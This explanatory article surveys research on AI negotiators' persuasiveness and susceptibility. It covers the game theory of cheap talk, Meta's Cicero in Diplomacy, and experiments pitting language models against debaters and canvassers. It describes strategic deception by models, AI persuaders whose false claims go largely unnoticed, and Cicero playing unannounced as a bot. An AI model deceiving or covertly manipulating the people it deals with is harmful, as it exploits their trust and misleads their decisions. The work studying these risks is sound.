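# Whether AI negotiators can persuade or be persuaded, and how each is measured

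## What counts as persuading, and being persuaded, in a negotiation

An AI negotiator is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language, with a person or another program, over things such as a price, a refund, a calendar slot, or an alliance in a board game. Nearly all current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text. As companies let these agents spend money and approve refunds, it matters how well they persuade and how easily they are persuaded. Persuasion means getting another party, by communication and without threats, to believe or do something it would not otherwise have believed or done. Susceptibility is how readily an agent changes its own belief or action when another party tries to persuade it, whether or not the reasons are good. High susceptibility is not always a defect, because it can benefit the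 agent's owner, as when a buyer's agent lowers its bid after reading an honest inspection report.

### Persuasion, offers, threats and deception

Haggling shows how persuasion differs from other ways of getting a deal. Suppose Mara wants $550 for a second-hand piano and has refused Tom's offer of $450. He could raise his offer to $500, which gives her a better deal without changing her opinion of the piano. He could keep his offer at $450 and show her that two of the hammers stick, a repair she had not accounted for. If she then accepts $450, he has persuaded her. He could also threaten to flood her shop's page with bad reviews unless she sells, or falsely claim that a dealer across town wants $420 for the same model. The last three approaches can all end in a sale at $450, so the sale price alone would not show which one Tom used.

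*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, defines influence as any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that appeals to the other's thinking and that the other could in principle resist. Rational persuasion works openly, through evidence and argument, while manipulation works covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation by means of a false belief. Under these definitions, Tom's imaginary dealer counts as dishonest persuasion, but the threatened reviews are not persuasion. Some philosophers use the word only for the honest kind. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad usage, which is also the common one in AI research, partly because anyone told to change a mind tends to mix rational persuasion with manipulation,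 and because selective use of true facts falls somewhere between them.

The reviews are a threat because Tom proposes to leave Mara worse off if she refuses, whereas an offer would leave her better off if she agreed. Coercion is control by force or by threats of this sort. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that "worse off" must be measured against a baseline, and that the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires. The reviews are a threat on either baseline. If Tom only said he would buy elsewhere, that would not be a threat in this sense, because Mara has no claim on his business and sellers lose customers every day. Threats are harder to identify when harm is normally expected, as in a war game where everyone expects a neighbour to attack.

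The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Tom could do this without lying by saying "I saw one for $420 last week" if the one he saw had no keys. Not every false statement in a negotiation is deceptive, because, as the entry notes, a negotiator who tells another "That is the highest I can go" may not intend to communicate anything false. Intention is hard to establish in a language model. Jones and Bergen leave it out of their definition, and use the term strategic deception only for a system that can produce true statements but misleads selectively when its rewards or instructions favour doing so.

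### What the two sides divide

Tom's real ceiling matters because Mara cannot see it. Suppose he would pay up to $600 rather than go without the piano, and she would take as little as $400 rather than keep it. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The $200 gap between them is the surplus, which the sale price divides between Mara and Tom. At a price *p*, Mara gains *p* − 400 and Tom gains 600 − *p*, so a sale at $450 gives her $50 of the surplus and him $150. If Tom's ceiling were $380, no price would suit both.

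Talk can shift the price by changing a party's reservation price, as mentioning the sticking hammers does once Mara realises that no other buyer will pay much either. It can also change what one party believes about the other's reservation price, as "I can't go any higher" is meant to do. In bargaining experiments, the researcher usually assigns both reservation prices in advance, so talk can change only what each party believes about the other's.

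### Why costless words can move a rational listener

Mara can check the hammers but not Tom's ceiling, and he faces no direct penalty for naming a false one. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds no one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think it is wrong to conclude that a rational listener should ignore all of it, because people respond to what they hear and a misinformed listener makes mistakes. Where the two sides' interests overlap, those mistakes hurt the speaker as well.

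In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs but does not know whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely. The payoffs are as follows.

| Sally's ability | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Low | Sally 0, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

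Without any talk, Rayco does best to assign Sally the undemanding job, which gives it an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. If Sally states her ability and Rayco believes her, she always gets the right job. Rayco's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, and hers rises from 0.5 to 1.5. She has no reason to lie, because lying would get her a job she does not want. But if a low-ability Sally got a payoff of 2 from the demanding job, and the other payoffs stayed the same, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it. Rayco would know this, so her claim would carry no information.

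Most negotiations lie between these two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens there. Suppose Sally's ability *t* can lie anywhere on a scale, and she wants Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*, a little higher than it is. An exact claim cannot be credible, because she would always inflate it, but a vague one can be. For example, suppose ability is evenly spread between 0 and 1, *b* is 0.1, and each side cares only about how far Rayco's belief falls from the one it would like. If "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, Rayco will put a "low" Sally at 0.15 on average and a "high" one at 0.65. A Sally whose ability is exactly 0.3 would like Rayco to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so she has no preference between the words. If her ability were lower she would prefer to say "low", and if it were higher she would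 prefer "high", so both words are honest. Costless messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. A third grade would be credible only if *b* were under one-twelfth, and even two grades stop being credible once *b* reaches a quarter.

The piano sale has some of this structure. Mara wants a high price and Tom a low one, but both lose if she holds out for more than he can pay and he leaves. Farrell and Rabin cite theoretical work in which cheap talk matters in bargaining for money, and an experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than is theoretically possible for bargainers with private information. They take this result as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. In theory, though, talk need not matter, because there is always another equilibrium, which game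 theorists call babbling, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker therefore has no reason to make sense. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the speaker and listener share a language and have no reason to mislead each other, but their judgement is only about people.

Negotiators also talk about what they will do, and this talk has to meet an extra condition to be credible. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each earn 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she earns nothing and the other earns 8. Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis earns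 more by joining her (9) than by hunting rabbits (8). But the promise is not self-signaling, because Artemis would also make it if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then earn 8 instead of 7 if Calliope hunted stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should not believe her. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that the talk would still do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt stag.

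### The rules of Diplomacy

Promises like Artemis's are central to Diplomacy, the board game that Allan Calhamer devised in the 1950s and that Meta's program Cicero, the best-known AI negotiator, plays. According to the rulebook from Wizards of the Coast (2008), the game is best with seven players, each of whom takes one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. They compete for territories marked as supply centers, and a player who captures a majority of them wins. There are no dice. *Introduction to Diplomacy*, from an archive of Calhamer's writings, describes how players negotiate before each round of moves, usually in pairs, for 30 minutes the first time and 15 minutes after that. They may negotiate in secret. Each player then writes down orders for their armies and fleets, and everyone reveals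 them at once, so no one can wait to see whether an ally has kept a promise. An army or fleet may support another player's move, and players need such help to advance because equal forces block each other. Players are free to write orders that break their promises. The quick-start rules from Renegade Game Studios list lying as part of the game but warn that the game is ultimately about building trust.

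### What would have happened anyway

Suppose England asks Germany to move a fleet into Sweden, and Germany does. England has persuaded Germany only if the fleet would otherwise have gone somewhere else, and the board does not show where that would have been. This is the counterfactual problem, and it affects every test of persuasion that scores success. (Some definitions avoid it by asking for less. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone, which a failed sales pitch also is.)

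One remedy is to record what each player plans to do before the conversation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked Diplomacy players for their planned moves before any messages passed. If Germany went to Sweden after England suggested it, they count the suggestion as persuasive only if Germany had planned to go elsewhere, such as the North Sea. This approach requires distinguishing an agent's initial intent (the action it plans before the conversation), its stated intention (the action it tells others it will take) and its final action (what it does after the conversation). A final action that differs from the stated intention is a broken commitment, whatever the reason. A change of plan doesn't prove that England persuaded Germany, which may have changed course because France also wrote to it or because it reconsidered on its own. The method also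 can't distinguish a fleet that moves to Sweden because England threatened to attack from one that moves because of a good argument.

The alternative is to use a comparison group that never received the message, as economists who study advertising and the news media have done for years. They measure the effect with the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish two versions. If 70 of 100 sellers who hear Tom's speech about hammers sell at $450, and only 60 of 100 do in a similar group that didn't hear it, then the speech moved ten people, assuming it put nobody off. The forward persuasion rate is those ten divided by the 40 who would not have sold without the speech, or 25%. It leaves out sellers who would have sold anyway, a case Jun and Lee call "preaching to the converted". The backward rate is the same ten divided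 by the 70 who did sell, or about 14%, which is the share of the sales that happened because of the speech. Reporting only that 70% of listeners sold would greatly overstate Tom's influence. However, a comparison group can't show which ten sellers he moved.

A comparison group is easy to create with AI agents, because a researcher can run the same game again without the messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small language models play repeated two-player games, including the stag hunt, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them, so the messages clearly changed behaviour. It is less clear whether one agent persuaded another, since any additional text in front of a model might steady its choices. For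 that reason, the researchers also replayed the games with unrelated dummy text in place of the partner's message.

A comparison can also be too broad to isolate persuasion. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conquest game in which players make private deals that nothing enforces. Language-model agents won 22.2% of games under the usual rules and 12.3% when the researchers barred them from negotiating. That difference measures the overall value of being able to negotiate. It includes the benefit of truces that both sides wanted from the start and of information about parts of the map a player could not see, so it doesn't show how much was due to persuasion.

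### What researchers record, and about whom

Researchers measure persuasion as a change in belief, a change in action, or a transfer of money or goods. The nine published tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues reran on a common set of models cover all three. In one, a language model playing the person to be persuaded, called a simulated persuadee, reports its stance on a claim before and after four rounds of argument. In another, the persuader must get the simulated persuadee to say a particular codeword without noticing. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and is scored on how many dollars, out of 100, the other model donates. A test about eating less meat falls between belief and action because it records what the simulated persuadee says it intends to eat.

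Each kind of record can mislead. A model that reports a new opinion may be agreeing out of something like politeness, and may act exactly as before. Actions are harder to fake, but they have many causes. Money is easy to count, and tests that count donations usually don't record what the agent intended to give beforehand, on the reasonable assumption that an agent gives nothing unless asked. But some agents give to anyone who asks, so a large donation from one of them is weak evidence that the appeal was good.

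Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, describe a game in which one agent, the requester, asks for money from another, the holder, which has $100 and instructions to keep as much of it as possible. The requester may appeal to emotion or logic but may not threaten or deceive. If the holder gives away $60, either the requester was persuasive or the holder was easy to persuade, and one game isn't enough to tell which. Some scoring rules have the same ambiguity. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), in which one model tries to convince another of a false fact, defines the listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. If the persuader succeeds in 70% of attempts, the listener's resistance is 30%, so both scores describe the pair of models rather than either one alone.

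A persuader's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages. When it used the most elaborate of three methods and also played the persuadee and the judge, it succeeded in 37% of attempts on a new benchmark and in 89 to 100% on three older ones. The benchmarks differ in their scenarios and rules for success as well as in their simulated persuadees, so the gap can't be attributed to the persuadees alone. Still, any one of these scores is not enough to establish how persuasive DeepSeek is.

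To separate the two parties' effects on the outcome, a researcher has to pair each party with different partners. Sadab and colleagues had fifteen agents play both roles against every other agent, 1,049 games in all, so each requester met both stubborn and generous holders, and each holder met the whole range of requesters. Dementaviciute and colleagues took a less demanding approach and used the same simulated persuadee for all fifteen of their models in every test that needed one. Their models' scores can be compared with one another, but only as measures of how well each model persuades that particular listener.

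## The case that AI systems persuade people

The evidence that AI systems can persuade people comes from a board game and from experiments. Meta's program Cicero did well at the game Diplomacy. More recently, researchers have matched language models against skilled human persuaders and measured how much each influenced the listener. Cicero's games are closer to real negotiation because its listeners were also its rivals, but the experiments give better evidence that the talking caused the change.

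### How Cicero plans its moves

Programs can learn to play chess or Go at a superhuman level by playing against copies of themselves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, explains why this is not enough for a game that involves cooperation. A program trained only this way may develop habits that human allies do not share, and in earlier work with language, such programs ended up exchanging messages that people could not interpret. Meta therefore relied heavily on records of human play. It obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in all.

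Cicero has a planner, which chooses moves, and a dialogue model, which writes messages. The planner starts from an imitation model that Meta trained on the human games. This model uses the board and the conversation so far to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. On its own, it is easily misled by false messages. In the supplement to the paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a position in which the model, playing England, gives a 94% chance of landing an army in Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but the model now gives Belgium an 85% chance. This is probably because people in the recorded games usually thanked each other for agreements that existed, so the model learned to treat thanks as a sign of an agreement.

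The planner corrects for this by assuming that players also want to do well. For each player, it looks for a set of probabilities that gives a high expected score but stays close to the imitation model's prediction. The probability of an action *a* comes out proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

where τ(*a*) is the imitation model's probability, *Q*(*a*) is the player's expected final score after that action, and λ sets how much the imitation model counts. Suppose that, after some friendly messages, the imitation model gives Germany a 20% chance of sending its fleet to Sweden and an 80% chance of sending it to the North Sea. Suppose also that Sweden would raise Germany's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where the seven players' scores add up to 1. If λ is 0.05, the predicted chance of Sweden rises from 20% to about 40%. If λ is 0.01, it rises to about 97%. A small λ describes a player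 who follows their own interests, and a large one describes a player who does what people usually do after such a conversation. Cicero cannot know which sort of player it faces, so it uses a range of values. It also repeats the calculation many times, because each player's best move depends on what the others do.

Cicero then picks the orders that do best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit the conversation. It replans every time it sends or receives a message, so other players can change its plans within limits. In one position, Cicero is playing France and has just proposed that it and England stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero plans to withdraw its fleet. If England says it cannot trust France, Cicero plans to attack. If England agrees only if France also moves two armies away from the coast, Cicero plans to withdraw the fleet but keep the armies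 where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

### How Cicero turns a plan into a message

The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Meta trained it to write messages that fit a plan, which is a set of moves for the sender and the recipient. The game records did not include these plans, and the orders players eventually gave were a poor substitute because players lie and change their minds. So the researchers had another model estimate what both players would do if they agreed and the conversation ended right after the message. They excluded the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from that model's training data. On a small test set, 97% of its estimates matched what the messages proposed.

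During a game, the planner supplies both Cicero's and the recipient's parts of the plan. Cicero's part is the set of orders it currently intends to give. For the recipient's part, the planner considers only moves the recipient is reasonably likely to make and picks the one that would help Cicero most. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and wants to enter Bulgaria, Austria's most useful plausible move may be to support it, and the dialogue model then writes a request for that support. Because the planner counts a move as more likely when it benefits the recipient, Cicero tends to ask for things the other player has some reason to grant.

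Several filters check each draft before Cicero sends it. Meta trained sixteen classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted ones, and together they rejected 53% of drafts in Cicero's league games. Another filter removes drafts that would make Cicero's own planned move look less likely. When the choice of message matters enough, a third filter takes eight drafts, predicts how the recipient would play after each, and discards the three that would leave Cicero worst off. Diplomacy experts compared discarded drafts with kept ones, and when they had a preference, they chose the kept draft 62% of the time. Meta added this filter largely to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to its target, but it also makes Cicero select messages partly by their predicted effect on the recipient's actions, which is central to human persuasion.

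### Cicero's record, and what winning can show

Meta entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy between August and October 2022, without telling the other players it was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. In 40 games against 82 people, Cicero sent 5,277 messages and scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. A game's points add up to 100%, so seven equal players would each get 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but no player expressed suspicion in messages during games.

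Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Cicero succeeded by combining strategic reasoning with dialogue, and they describe its messages as largely honest and helpful, which critics dispute. They also say it could change people's minds. In their example, from a test game, one of the researchers played Turkey. Cicero, playing France, asked for Tunis and suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called those targets impossible, but agreed once Cicero listed the fleet moves that would lead to Rome. This is rational persuasion, like Tom showing Mara the sticking hammers, because Cicero pointed out something about the position that Turkey had missed. But it is a single exchange that the researchers selected, and one of them was the listener. They acknowledge that Cicero planned its messages only around the current turn's moves, without accounting for their effect on relationships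 over the whole game, and that it had little control over when to ask questions, reveal information or explain itself.

The league results are reasonable evidence that Cicero could persuade people. Its opponents could ignore it or ally against it, so it would have had trouble getting support if they had found it confusing or untrustworthy. However, the final score combines skill at talking with skill at giving orders, so a player who talks only adequately can still score well by giving better orders than everyone else.

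Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in the league games with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted attacks in which one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these per game with its final orders and would have taken part in about 2.1 with its earlier ones. The human players in those games managed 3.5. Talking therefore improved Cicero's coordination with other players. But the other players' orders are the same in both counts, so the difference shows that Cicero adjusted to them and does not show that it persuaded them.

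The other comparison uses games among programs. Cicero scored 32.0% when it played six copies of a simpler agent that imitates human players, but 13.7% when the researchers stopped it from sending messages. This gain seems to have depended more on the number of messages than on their content. Cicero scored slightly better, at 35.8%, without the filters that catch nonsense, and 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. Brown and colleagues explain that in the human games, players who exchanged many friendly messages also tended to treat each other well, so the imitation agents became friendly towards anyone who wrote a lot. Sending more messages to six copies of Cicero made almost no difference. To show that Cicero persuaded people, researchers need a record of what those people planned before it wrote to them. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected such records when they retested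 Cicero in 2024.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

An experiment can avoid much of this difficulty by assigning listeners at random to different persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human.

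The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included ordinary online survey workers, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000 on top of hourly pay and a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion, beyond any shift in the control group.

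| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
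| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. Their lead ranged from 4.6 points over the uncoached debaters to 8.2 over the survey workers, and they led on all ten issues. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and the most persuasive, a coached debater, was still 4 points behind the AI systems. Of the listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

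The coaching was meant to test whether people could catch up with the AI by studying it. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. Their results improved by only one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

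The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. A restricted version that wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds performed the same as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points. This suggests that the AI's advantage lies in how much it can write, but the AI still matched some of the world's best debaters under similar limits on length and speed.

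In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from the same firm competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity in earlier campaigns. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of their own £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a plausible range of about 11 to 18 pence.

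These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed listeners again in September 2026. For the first three experiments, this was five to ten months after the conversations. Among the listeners who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

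Other large experiments also found that current models can persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

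### Why quantity of information might matter

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won in the debate experiments because they gave listeners more information. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI had to write short, slow messages, its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching the listener something fell by about 12 points, while its ratings for being enjoyable and understanding fell about half as much.

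More claims might help because each adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the argument a given listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't isolate the effect of the claims, because the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages at once. For example, a listener who gets 294 words within a second may have less chance to think of objections.

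The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up. The experiments suggest that few listeners would notice if a negotiator relied on false claims.

The petition experiments show that this explanation has limits. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, and supplying information about the issue was the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. How well a strategy changed opinions did not predict how well it got people to sign. Facts alone also can't explain the AI's success in the donation experiment. It was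 instructed to give facts about what a donation achieves, but listeners rated it above the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, including appeals to emotion and help with planning how to act.

### Why people argue back less with an AI

People may also argue less with an AI, which could make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move each participant away from their initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and changed their minds more.

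Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying when they think it can't be done. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Each rebuttal requires a person to come up with another reason for their existing view, which strengthens it, so someone who doesn't argue back is easier to persuade.

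Three variations support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message. This effect is separate from the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because their listeners were not told what they were talking to. An AI that says it is an AI might therefore be even more persuasive in a conversation about politics or exercise.

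An AI would probably gain less from this effect in a negotiation. Mara would be trying to talk Tom's AI agent up to $550, the kind of goal that made Tomaino's participants argue more. If the agent raised its offer even once, she would also see that its position could change. The effect might persist where people assume that an AI has no discretion, as when a customer asks a company's chatbot for a refund and takes its first refusal as final.

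### Does this carry over to bargaining?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that they apply much to negotiation. Someone who moves 13 points on a policy question gives up nothing, and someone who donates gives up at most a £1 bonus. Mara loses whatever Tom gains on the price, so she has reason to discount what he tells her, as Rayco does when Sally would benefit from lying. She may also know more about her piano than Tom's agent does, so the agent would have few facts to overwhelm her with. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they did not test experienced negotiators, who might do better against AI than debaters and canvassers did. The extra petition signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and the other side in a negotiation rarely starts out in agreement.

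Beliefs affect the price even when interests are opposed. If an AI agent convinces Mara that demand for old pianos is weak, she will accept less. Her suspicion may protect her less than the sceptic expects, since listeners in the experiments were poor at distinguishing true claims from false ones. But those listeners had less reason to be on guard, and no one has shown that people with money at stake are equally bad at it. The donation experiment comes somewhat closer to bargaining, because the money the AI raised came from the listener. In Diplomacy, the listeners were competing directly with Cicero, and enough of them still cooperated with it for it to do well.

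Bargaining also removes two obstacles that limit AI persuasion elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks the hard part is getting people's attention and then changing their views for good. A political campaign faces both obstacles. A buyer's agent already has the seller's attention, because she wants to sell. The agent also only has to change her mind until she accepts an offer, because the sale stands even if she later decides the piano was worth more.

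## The case that Cicero won by strategy and not by talk

The 2022 league showed that Cicero could beat people, but not how much its messages helped. Wongkamjan and colleagues retested it in new games and recorded the moves players initially intended. Cicero won most of these games, but when people tried to change another person's move, they succeeded about twice as often as Cicero did. The researchers concluded that Cicero wins because it chooses good moves, and that it has not mastered the persuasion and deception that the best human players rely on.

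The study's evidence that Cicero persuades less well than people is fairly good, although some features of the study may exaggerate the gap. Its evidence that talking did little to help Cicero is weaker. Both findings are about a system from 2022, and the general-purpose language models that researchers have since tested at Diplomacy have different strengths.

### Turning messages into moves

To tell whether a message changed a move, researchers must know which move the message was about. The new games produced 27,665 messages, too many to check by hand, so Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to match messages to moves. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a standard notation for who does what to whom in a sentence, regardless of its wording. They adapted it to Diplomacy by adding game terms, such as abbreviations for provinces, and leaving out small talk.

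In one example, England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia if it were in Sweden next turn, and adds "I will support you there." To identify the units, a reader has to know that England wrote the message, England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait next to Sweden. The AMR version records that the English fleet will support the German fleet's move into Sweden.

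Researchers had annotators label 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. About half didn't mention moves, and only 598 contained complete information. The rest omitted something the players could see on the board, such as which unit would move. The researchers then trained a language model on these annotations. It improved from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard 100-point measure of how well its output matched the annotators', which still leaves many errors. Most of the gain came from training it on the language of the game, and a little came from giving it each message's sender and recipient.

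### The two formulas

Human players entered their initial intents before each round of negotiation. For Cicero, the researchers logged the orders its planner passed to its dialogue model. They took everyone's final orders from the game.

Suppose player *i* tells player *j* that it will take an action *a*, and *F*ᵢ is the set of orders that *i* finally gives. Then

broken commitment = 1 if *a* is not in *F*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

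Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment. For persuasion, *a* is instead an action that *i* suggests to *j*. If *I*ⱼ is the set of orders *j* planned before the conversation and *F*ⱼ is the set *j* finally gives, then

persuasion = 1 if *a* is in *F*ⱼ and not in *I*ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies both formulas to England's suggestion that Germany move to Sweden. In all three cases, Germany agrees.

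| Case | Germany's initial intent | Germany's final action | Did England persuade Germany? | Did Germany break a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | North Sea | Sweden | Yes | No |
| Already planning the move | Sweden | Sweden | No | No |
| Promise broken | North Sea | Norway, attacking England | No | Yes |

Germany would also break a commitment if it agreed in good faith, then sent the fleet to Denmark because France looked dangerous, and forgot to tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as a broken commitment because England may have relied on the promise whether or not Germany meant to keep it.

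Both formulas deal with one move at a time, but much of the persuasion in Diplomacy is about more than a single move. A player might talk Germany into a lasting alliance without ever naming a move. England might also persuade Germany to stick with a move it already planned but had doubts about, and neither formula would count that as persuasion.

### What happened in the games

The researchers ran 24 games. People filled 69 of the 168 seats, two to four per game, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game usually ended after fourteen turns of movement. Unlike Meta, the researchers told players in advance that they would face a bot, and asked them to guess which opponents were human. Players also marked each message they sent as true, a lie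 or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It had 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. It also finished with more supply centers than people did, on average, with each of the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 and people 1.0, and narrowest for Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9.

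People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often those attempts succeeded, along with broken commitments as a share of all messages.

| Sender | Receiver | Messages | Persuasion success rate | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
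| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.57% |

When writing to people, human players changed the listener's move in about one attempt in five, and Cicero did so in about one in nine. This is the most useful comparison because the listeners are the same. People also persuaded Cicero less often than they persuaded each other, succeeding in 8.6% of attempts compared with 21.1%. Whether Cicero's resistance was a strength depends on how good their suggestions were.

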